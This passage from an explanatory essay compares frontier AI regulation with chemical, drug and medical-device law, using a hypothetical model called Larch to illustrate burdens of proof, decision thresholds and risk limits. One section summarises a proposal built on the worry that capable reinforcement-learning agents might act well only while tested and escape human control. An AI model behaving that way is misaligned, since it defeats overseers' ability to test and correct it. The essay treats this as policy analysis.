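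The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk. He read the statute as allowing a new limit only if the agency first finds a "significant risk" that the limit would reduce. He also required the agency to show that such a risk was at least more likely than not. Only three of the nine justices, including Stevens, joined the passage on the burden of proof. A fourth agreed that the agency had to find a significant risk, and four dissented.

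Stevens gave two examples of how to judge whether a risk is significant. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Stevens left it to the agency to decide where the line falls between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

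"More likely than not" describes how confident the agency must be, while "one in a thousand" describes the size of the risk. An agency that is 60 percent sure that a chemical kills one worker in a thousand has met its burden of proof, even though nearly every worker will survive. The agency may also make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support.

OSHA might have won under this test. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers, not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA had never found that the risk was significant, and Stevens expressed no opinion on whether the record could support that finding. In 1987, after a nine-year delay for workers, the agency adopted the same limit again, this time with a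 risk assessment.

Stevens had a good reason for putting the burden of proof on OSHA. Scientists knew or suspected that thousands of workplace substances caused cancer, and OSHA's policy would have let it impose enormous costs for little benefit. He also said OSHA would not have to wait for deaths before acting. Yet much of the evidence against benzene came from workers who had already died, including seven more leukaemia deaths than expected in a group of about 600. Putting the burden on the regulator works less well when the first sign of a danger might be a catastrophe.

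Under this rule, Larch goes on sale, because the regulator put the chance that it is too dangerous at 30 percent, which is below "more likely than not". Cautious assumptions about the biology might raise that estimate, but the company would have no reason to run the beginners' trial, since the result could only help the regulator's case.

### Screening new chemicals

Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress amended in 2016, a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The agency may extend the review by up to 90 days. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings:

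- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA must ban or limit it as far as necessary to protect against that risk.
- The available information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation. EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical.
- Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk. EPA must issue the same kind of order.
- The company will make the chemical in substantial quantities, and a lot of it will reach people or the environment. EPA must again issue an order, even if nothing suggests that the chemical is harmful.
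- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The company may start production at once.

When evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement permits a government to act, but section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to issue an order. The order may restrict the chemical only as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, and EPA may not consider costs when it judges whether a risk is unreasonable. The order need not be a ban, and the company may produce the chemical within the order's limits while it gathers the missing information.

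Congress also changed what happens when the agency is late. SCHF, a coalition of health and environmental groups, points out that the original law set an "ironclad deadline" that applied whether or not EPA had acted. Once it passed, a company could go ahead. Now EPA must refund the fee and still make a finding, and the company has to wait for it, so a shortage of staff no longer lets unreviewed chemicals onto the market.

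The law still doesn't require a company to test a chemical before notifying EPA. The company must submit the health and safety data it already has or can reasonably obtain, according to *The Toxic Substances Control Act Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. EPA therefore often has to infer a chemical's effects from its structure and from similar chemicals. The National Law Review reported that EPA relied on such inferences for all of its first four clearances under the amended law. The agency can order tests, but it can also clear a chemical with hardly any testing.

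Chemical companies say the system drives innovation abroad. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) describes a congressional hearing in January 2026 at which a manager at the ingredients company dsm-firmenich said that notices had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, said that over 80 percent of active reviews had passed the 90-day deadline and that 70 percent of its members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States. Tracey Woodruff, a health scientist, replied that EPA had approved the "overwhelming" majority of new chemicals since the amendment. These claims can all be true if EPA approves most chemicals late and with restrictions.

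The cause of the delays is less clear. At a Senate hearing in March, an industry witness blamed the words "may present", which he said lead EPA to restrict nearly everything, including low-risk biodegradable ingredients. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, noted that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left within a year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that EPA had reduced its backlog only slightly by the middle of the year. The fall in notices shows that something has gone wrong, but not whether the rule is bad or the agency is too small to apply it. Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought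 in November that the outgoing Congress might still renew EPA's power to charge fees but would probably not change the substance of the law.

A regulator with EPA's powers could restrict Larch on any of three grounds. The four-day biology test is too limited for a reasoned evaluation, the answers about viruses suggest that the model may present an unreasonable risk, and a public release would mean substantial exposure. The regulator might order the company to keep the biology answers switched off until it had run the beginners' trial.

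Section 5 also addresses tests that go out of date. After considering factors such as the volume produced and the type, size and duration of exposure, EPA may declare a use of a chemical a "significant new use", which requires a new notice. Larch's web access and the thousands of copies running for weeks would be good candidates for such a designation. But EPA has to write a rule to designate a use, and a model can change several times while officials draft it.

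### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires the tests that the American law on new chemicals leaves out. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making a chemical in the EU or putting it on the market there until they have completed any registration the regulation requires. Companies must generally register a chemical if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year. They must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes they must also assess the chemical's safety.

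The rule is less strict than its name suggests. Within about three weeks of receiving a file, the European Chemicals Agency checks that it is complete, but does not assess the quality of the studies. It later examines only a share of the files in depth. Registration mostly imposes a duty to produce evidence, which lawyers distinguish from a duty to persuade somebody with it. If the authorities later want to restrict a registered chemical, they generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

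REACH also lists certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer, that companies may use after a set date only with an authorisation. To get one, a company must show the authorities that it adequately controls the risk or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

Makers of chemicals already on the market got more time and could keep selling them while they prepared files, with the last deadline in 2018. A similar rule for AI would need a provision for models that people already use.

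Whether Larch could be sold would depend on the list of required tests. If the list included a beginners' trial, Larch would stay off the market until the company had run one. If it required only "a biology evaluation", the four-day test could pass the completeness check. No list could sensibly require the missing test of thousands of cooperating copies. The tonnage bands would also need a substitute, perhaps the number of users, but that measures exposure, not how dangerous a model is when one person uses it.

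### Approval on the applicant's proof

American drug law moved the burden of proving safety to companies in stages. A 1906 law let the government remove bad medicines only after they had gone on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, and the following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before sale. A company could still sell a drug if the Food and Drug Administration didn't object in time. Amendments in 1962 ended this default approval and also required companies to prove that their drugs work.

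In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. A drug company first tests a drug on animals, then checks basic toxicity in a small group of people, usually healthy ones, and then runs larger trials in patients for safety and effectiveness. It submits the results to the FDA, which must refuse approval if it cannot tell from them whether the drug is safe for its proposed use. Makers of the highest-risk medical devices, such as replacement heart valves, must similarly provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness.

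None of this requires proof that a product will do no harm, which is the demand Peterson criticised. The FDA, for example, approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because they help patients more than they hurt them.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that required testing and the regulator's power to block a drug's sale strengthen each other. A company follows the regulator's testing instructions because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and it has reason to behave well because the same officials will review its next drug. Most of the cost comes from the experiments done before the decision.

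The FDA would not approve Larch on the current evidence. The written questions about viruses resemble what drug regulators call a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. Tumour growth, for example, may be used in place of survival. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts that outcome, and nobody has shown that Larch's exam answers predict what beginners can do in a laboratory. The FDA would also require the company to prove that Larch benefits the hospitals waiting for it. No rule described so far requires such proof before a first sale.

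If the regulator approved Larch now and required the trial afterwards, the company might not finish the trial. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. An approval that expires unless the company finishes the trial would be safer, because the company would then lose money by being late.

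### Clearance by similarity

Most medical devices that need FDA review before sale do not go through the full approval process. Under section 510(k) of the federal drug and device law, the maker instead shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions.

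The predicate may itself have gone on sale because it resembled an older device. The chain can run back to a product that nobody ever had to prove safe and that was on sale before Congress began regulating devices this way in 1976. Each comparison may look reasonable while the differences add up. Suppose a hip implant fails in 2 percent of patients, and each new version fails 10 percent more often than the last, too small a difference for a reviewer to notice. After ten comparisons the failure rate is 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5.2 percent.

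DePuy recalled its metal hip implant, the ASR XL, in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. The FDA had cleared the implant without a clinical trial. Writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced that clearance back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

For low-risk products with small changes, the 510(k) route avoids a lot of pointless testing and lets a newcomer build on a rival's product. It suits Larch poorly. The company would compare Larch with its previous model, which has the same general purpose and perhaps a good record. But Larch answers questions about viruses better and can use the web, and a careful reviewer would say these differences raise new safety questions. A lenient reviewer might clear Larch, and the next model would then only have to resemble Larch. Comparing every new model with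 one fixed, thoroughly tested model would limit how far models could drift from what had been tested. This is also relevant to the "similarly safe" exemption in the EU's code for AI developers.

### An FDA for AI

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like system for large-scale AI releases, and several companies and campaign groups have proposed some form of licensing. Such a system would go further than American state laws on frontier models, which rely mainly on disclosure and reporting. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that it would work yet, because drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI doesn't meet.

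A drug regulator knows what it is approving because a molecule stays the same after the trials, and later reports from thousands of patients concern the same product. Developers and customers can keep changing an AI model after it is tested, as Larch's developer did after the network tests, and those changes can alter the risk. Companies that adapt a model for customers may also know too little about it to test it properly.

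It is also hard to decide when to require approval. A failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs as well as for release.

They worry most about measurement. Drug regulators know many of the ways a drug can cause harm, such as liver damage, and have statistical methods for estimating how often it will. Nobody has comparable indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, and testers tend to examine only the dangers they have already imagined. Banking regulators made this mistake before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

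A veto also needs enforcement. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and frontier developers face far less scrutiny than banks. Large training runs need so much computing power that the firms supplying it could probably detect them, but developers may move to countries with weaker rules.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval before AI systems are released. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and European countries, which once had looser drug rules than the United States, tightened them instead of competing through weaker standards. Regulators could use lighter rules for AI to learn what to measure, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen first.

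The measurement problem weakens the case for an approval system, but it is no reason to put the burden on the regulator, who would need the same missing measurements to prove that a model is dangerous. The enforcement problem is more specific to licensing, because a veto achieves little if a developer can train and release a model unnoticed.

Critics reply that approval would protect the largest companies, which can afford compliance departments and long trials, and would delay useful products. The first objection is hard to dismiss because Carpenter and Ezell themselves suggest that approval may be feasible only in an industry with few firms, which is what these critics fear. Exempting small developers would help only if their models were also less dangerous, and that may become less true as training gets cheaper. Approval would also hold back some innovation, but how much depends on which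 tests the regulator requires. A three-month trial for models that do well on questions about viruses would hold back far less than a full set of trials for every update. Some critics prefer to rely on lawsuits after harm occurs, but medicine uses both lawsuits and prior approval.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, offer a way to start regulating without detailed approval tests. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. They would first require developers to follow broad safety principles while regulators and outside parties closely watch how they do so. More specific rules would follow as knowledge grows. Larch's developer would have to explain why four days of biology testing was enough, and the regulator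 would judge the explanation. This is easier for officials than writing the test themselves, but they still need enough expertise to recognise a bad explanation.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell made a stricter proposal in "Regulating advanced artificial agents" (*Science*, 2024). They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. Developers may train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it learns to act in ways that bring it more reward. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to stop people from withholding its reward, which could mean escaping human control.

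A capable agent that can tell it is being tested may behave well until the test is over, so a pass proves little. But if the testers give it a real opportunity to escape control, the test itself may be disastrous. Cohen and his co-authors concluded that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

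Under drug law, a company that is refused approval can come back with better evidence. Under this proposal, no test result could be good enough, so it amounts to a ban unless somebody finds another kind of proof, perhaps by studying how the agent works internally. The argument has become more plausible since some models were found to distinguish tests from real use, but that ability does not show that a model has a long-term goal or would deceive its testers to pursue it. The argument is strongest for very capable agents trained to pursue long-term goals, and weaker for agents that testers can still contain.

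The ban would also need a rule for which systems it covers. A regulator can't safely test whether an agent is capable enough to be dangerous, so it would have to rely on indirect signs such as the computing power used in training. A rule based on these signs would cover some harmless systems and, as training became more efficient, miss some dangerous ones.

A ban gives no company a licence that its rivals lack, but incumbents with profitable models just below the boundary would still be protected from more capable competitors. A ban could also cause a greater loss of innovation than an approval system, because customers want agents that can carry out long projects, and a company could not win permission by doing more tests. That loss is easier to accept if the ban covers only agents that could escape control, since governments could lift the ban later but might not be able to regain control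 of an escaped agent.

Larch's file lacks the facts needed to tell whether the ban covers it. Customers will run its copies for weeks, but that alone does not make it the kind of agent that Cohen and his co-authors describe. The regulator would have to ask how the company trained Larch, what the training rewarded, and over how long a period.

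## Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

The default rules for chemicals, drugs and devices determine which mistake a regulator will tend to make when there is little evidence. They don't measure how bad each mistake would be. A false alarm deprives people of a model that was safe enough, and a missed danger leads to the release of a harmful one. Decision theory offers a simple way to compare the two mistakes.

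### A threshold from two costs

Let *B* be the loss from withholding a safe model and *H* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, each compared with the right decision. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Withholding is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Release is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. The regulator should withhold the model when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to:

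*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. Larch's regulator started from 30 percent, and at that probability withholding is right whenever *H* is more than about 2.3 times *B*.

The formula also gives a reason for choosing one standard of proof over another. If the threshold is 1 percent, a regulator with the burden of proof must show that the probability of danger is above 1 percent, while a company with the burden must show with at least 99 percent confidence that the model is safe. These amount to the same rule, so who has the burden matters much less once the standard is based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

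*H* includes only harm that withholding would prevent. If a rival will sell an equally capable model next month, keeping Larch off the market prevents little harm, and the threshold rises. Likewise, *B* includes only benefits that people can't get from models already on sale.

### When the experts disagree

Suppose the experts study Larch further and lower their estimates of the probability of danger, so that the least worried now puts it at 0.5 percent and the most worried at 5 percent. *H* is still 99 times *B*.

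| Probability of danger | Expected loss from release | Expected loss from withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.495*B* | 0.995*B* | Release |
| 5% | 4.95*B* | 0.95*B* | Withhold |

The 1 percent threshold lies inside the experts' range, so the answer depends on which expert the regulator believes. The regulator could instead take a weighted average of these two estimates, which would exceed 1 percent if the most worried expert got more than one-ninth of the weight. But the formula doesn't determine that weight, so the regulator would have to set it by judging the experts.

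The regulator could also pay for another test. If the two experts get equal weight, their average estimate is 2.75 percent, and without more evidence the regulator withholds Larch. If the beginners' trial would show which expert is right, there is a 50 percent chance that the regulator could release Larch, which would cut the expected loss from 0.995*B* to 0.495*B*. The trial is worth 0.25*B*, before subtracting its cost and accounting for the delay. If Larch will be obsolete in a year, a three-month trial leaves only nine months to sell it, so the trial loses about a quarter of its value, assuming that Larch's benefits and risks both build up evenly over the year.

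A test is useful only if at least one possible result would change the decision. If the estimates ranged from 2 to 5 percent, finding out which was right would not help the regulator choose between release and refusal, because all of them would be above the threshold.

### Red, amber and green

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kaivanto (2025) adds the quality of the test to this calculation. Under the innovation principle, a European industry group's answer to precaution, officials should assess and address how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible because both require officials to weigh the harm from false alarms and missed dangers. The strong versions conflict because under each, one error is considered so bad that no benefit could make up for it.

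In Kaivanto's model, a regulator sees a test score. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the scores overlap. A number called *d*′ measures how well the test separates them: it is the distance between the two average scores divided by the spread of scores around each average. The regulator picks a cut-off and restricts models that score above it. The best cut-off is the score that is *R* times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, where

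*R* = [(1 − *p*) × *B*] / [*p* × *H*]

*R* is the expected loss from a false alarm divided by the expected loss from a missed danger, both calculated from the probability of danger before the test. If the test provides no information, the regulator restricts the model when *R* is below 1, as in the threshold formula.

When *R* is very small, the cut-off is so low that almost any score would be above it, so the regulator restricts the model without waiting for a result (red). When *R* is very large, almost no score would reach the cut-off, so the regulator allows the release at once (green). In between, the result could go either way, so the regulator waits and monitors (amber). How small or large *R* must be for the regulator to act without waiting depends on the quality of the test and on how large a chance of a surprising result the regulator is willing to ignore.

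The table applies Kaivanto's formula to Larch. Given one safe and one dangerous model, the weak test scores the dangerous one higher 56 percent of the time, and the good test 92 percent.

| Probability of danger before the test | Weak test (*d*′ = 0.2) | Good test (*d*′ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Green: almost no model would score above the cut-off | Amber: 9% of safe models and 74% of dangerous ones would |
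| 5% | Red: almost every model would score above the cut-off | Amber: 43% of safe models and 97% of dangerous ones would |

The two experts reach opposite conclusions with the weak test, and hardly any result could change either one's mind. With the good test, both would base their decision on the result, although they would set different cut-offs. Kaivanto uses the same reasoning to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science act on their own view of how bad a false alarm or a missed danger would be, so some demand a ban while others want no restrictions.

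Kaivanto also insists that officials specify the restriction before they estimate the losses, because these differ between restrictions. Suppose that switching off Larch's biology answers would sacrifice a tenth of *B* and prevent nine-tenths of *H*. The threshold for this measure is 0.1/(0.1 + 89.1), or about 0.11 percent, and even the least worried expert's estimate is above that. At 5 percent, the measure also has a lower expected loss than withholding Larch altogether (0.59*B* against 0.95*B*). The experts can therefore agree on what to do even if they disagree about how dangerous Larch is.

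A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, usually lasting about six months, in which a firm tests a new product on a limited scale. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016. The limits reduce the harm a missed danger could cause, which keeps the decision in the amber range while the regulator learns about the product and its risks.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of AI but not for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model or estimate how much harm each error would do. Some of these models also run on users' own computers and spread easily across borders. Limiting the number of customers, as a sandbox does, limits the damage from a bad loan product, but a single customer could be enough to cause an epidemic. Opening Larch to two hundred vetted laboratories would make a disaster less likely without making it much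 smaller.

Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will dispute every number in the model. The model is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. Two officials who disagree about releasing Larch can use it to find out whether they differ about the probability that Larch is dangerous, how bad each kind of error would be, or the quality of the test.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

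The threshold formula treats the decision as final, but a regulator can often decide again later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when people will later learn more about the benefits of preserving it. Development is irreversible, so preserving the wilderness has the extra value of letting people decide again once they know more. Economists call this quasi-option value, and in Kaivanto's model it increases the loss from a missed danger.

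Christian Gollier and two co-authors extended the idea in 2000 to actions that increase future risk. They found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter limits early on, though in some cases only under particular assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. This is the opposite of the common argument that uncertainty is a reason to delay regulation.

The value of delaying Larch depends on how the company would release it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though it can't take back advice that somebody has already used. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can't recall the copies, so the case for waiting is stronger. But waiting has this extra value only if somebody uses the time to learn more about the model. Waiting can also do irreversible harm if patients die who would have lived with Larch's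 help.

Delaying a restriction is also risky. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic, in which a border closure works best before anyone knows much about the disease. They argue that where harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of acting early only adds up. If the damage doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it 16 times as large, while four weeks of extra safeguards are four times the burden of one week. Cost-benefit analysis can then support early action on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from testers who have deliberately tried to make a model misbehave.

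The argument applies only if the harm really grows in this way. Kolt and colleagues treat how connected an AI system is to other systems as a central consideration, and they leave the study of particular settings to future work. Their reasoning fits Larch's thousands of copies acting on the web better than it fits a single user asking about viruses. An engineered virus could spread exponentially, but only after somebody had made it, and a month's delay in restricting Larch would not necessarily multiply the number of people trying to make one.

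### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance and is "literally paralyzing". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids every option. A regulator who had to prevent every possible harm could neither release Larch nor withhold it, because releasing it might help somebody make a weapon and withholding it might leave a disease undiagnosed or a hospital's software open to attack.

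Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer involved this kind of trade-off. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and many cost more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto counts such side effects against the restriction, which makes a red light less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Sunstein's objection applies to the strong precautionary principle, which he distinguishes from the weak version in an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. A regulator following the weak version, as stated in the Rio Declaration, can compare the risks on both sides and so is not paralysed.

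In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) instead recommends balancing costs against benefits. That works well when people can estimate the probabilities. But it also leaves Larch's regulator undecided, because the estimates range from 0.5 to 5 percent and the threshold is 1 percent.

### Choosing by the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for such situations in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). The rule, known as maximin, is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. Gardiner limits it with conditions that he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

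- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Larch meets the third condition, because a biological attack could kill thousands of people. It arguably meets the fourth, because the virus answers point to a specific way this could happen. Whether scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity meet the fourth condition is more disputed. The first condition is partly met, because the experts have given numbers, but these differ by a factor of ten and rest on limited evidence.

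The second condition is the hardest to meet. People who expect frontier models to cure diseases care a great deal about the gains, so they would reject maximin as a reason for a permanent ban. But if the company's previous model stays on sale during a three-month delay, customers lose only the improvement for that time. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a pause for the beginners' trial much better than they support a permanent ban on Larch.

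Maximin also requires that the cautious option have a better worst case. Some opponents of restrictions say its worst case is no better, because a hostile government could gain a decisive lead in AI while others hold back. If that is realistic, both options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and maximin supports caution much less strongly.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly by requiring precautions to be proportional. This first requires consistency, which means that officials must state how serious a harm has to be, and how good the evidence for it has to be, to justify a precaution, and the same criteria must not also count against that precaution. It also requires efficiency, which means that officials should prefer the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

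Suppose the regulator acts only on credible, product-specific evidence that thousands of people could die. The system's answers about viruses might meet that standard. If nobody has comparable evidence that a three-month delay would kill thousands, the regulator can delay the release without violating its own standard. Switching off the biology answers would also be consistent, and it would be more efficient if it gave nearly the same protection with fewer drawbacks.

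Larch's ability to find flaws in software is a harder case for Steel. Criminals could use the flaws to attack hospitals, and hospitals could use the same information to fix their software. If the evidence for both outcomes is equally good, a rule strict enough to justify withholding Larch would also rule out withholding it, as Sunstein predicted. The regulator would have to look for a measure that avoids the conflict, such as giving defenders access first.

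### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

All these methods depend on evidence, and people disagree about how long governments should wait for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't rank these two mistakes.

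Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get. Companies control much of it and can choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a record without disasters can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

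Some industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". A former research head at British American Tobacco later wrote that demanding scientific proof always leads to inaction and delay. This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company with something to lose asks for more research, but it is not evidence that a particular AI model is dangerous.

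Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Limited knowledge can justify postponing a substantive rule, and they do not conclude that governments should impose bans on weak evidence. But they see limited knowledge as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce information, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

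The threshold formula supports much of this. If a registration rule turns out to be unnecessary, the loss is mostly some paperwork, so *B* is tiny and even a small probability of danger justifies the rule. An independent assessment that takes months is a greater burden and needs a better reason. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by noting that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They also argue that the information would lead to stricter rules, as some fear, only if it persuaded policymakers. But process rules only give the regulator better information about Larch, and the regulator must still decide whether to release it.

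One target of their criticism is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which argued that "highly committal" policies should rest on strong evidence of the risks they address. Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025, and by then the two sides were close. The *Science* article acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies exploited uncertainty, and argues that policy should help produce evidence faster. It recommends incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also favours "if-then" protocols, which would let people who disagree about when a danger will appear agree in advance on what to do if it does.

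The *Science* article also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. This is a sensible way to estimate *H*, and one of Larch's experts makes the same comparison with textbooks. The baseline has to stay fixed, though, or small increases can add up unnoticed, as with the hip implants.

People still disagree about how much evidence a burdensome restriction needs. A high standard for every restriction is hard to defend, because the right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed danger would each do. A burdensome restriction needs more evidence than a light one, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe needs less than one meant to prevent a nuisance.

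Other critics are more sceptical of early regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until people understand AI's marginal risks, and California's governor made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid policies that commit them heavily to one view of the future. Gardiner treats the same lack of probabilities as one condition for choosing by the worst case. So the two sides disagree partly about whether the worst case is realistic and how much people would give up to avoid it.

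The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, goes further, arguing that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits. It draws on Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which companies may try a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later. Kaivanto regards the foundation's position as a mirror image of the most extreme form of precaution.

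These critics have a point that false alarms are easy to overlook. A victim of a dangerous product can appear on the news, but a patient whom an unreleased product would have saved usually doesn't know it. Permissionless innovation is also a reasonable default for most software, because the maker can fix most problems after release. If a photo editor's worst failure would do twice as much harm as the product does good, the threshold is 33 percent. To apply the same default to Larch, a regulator would have to believe that the probability of danger is below 1 percent, that *H* is much smaller than 99 times *B*, or that somebody could undo the harm afterwards.

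## Where the line of acceptable risk is drawn

The threshold formula sets no upper limit on risk, so it allows a model's release even when a disaster is likely, if the benefits are large enough. Regulators of dangerous industries usually add a risk limit that applies regardless of the benefits, a duty to keep reducing the risk, or both.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three types of criterion for judging risk. An equity-based criterion gives everyone the same minimum protection, but the fixed limits it sets can lead assessors to plan for unrealistic worst cases. A utility-based criterion weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, but puts no ceiling on risk. A technology-based criterion requires the best available controls in all circumstances, so a furniture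 factory would have to be as clean as a medicines plant. HSE's own system combines all three.

### Limits on the risk of death

HSE divides risks into three regions. It treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. It calls a risk in the bottom region "broadly acceptable", because people regard risks of that size as trivial in daily life. In between, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits if the risk is properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

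The table gives HSE's boundaries for risks of death, along with two American standards.

| Regulator and risk | Limit or goal |
|---|---|
| HSE, death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| HSE, death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE, death of either | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million a year |
| HSE, one accident that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
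| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, death of a person living near a reactor | At most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, and 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes |
| US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

HSE first suggested the limit for workers in a document on nuclear power stations. The limit for the public is ten times stricter and covers people who have a risk imposed on them for the wider good of society. Anyone who might die in an attack planned with Larch's help is in that position. HSE chose one in a million as the lower boundary because it is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

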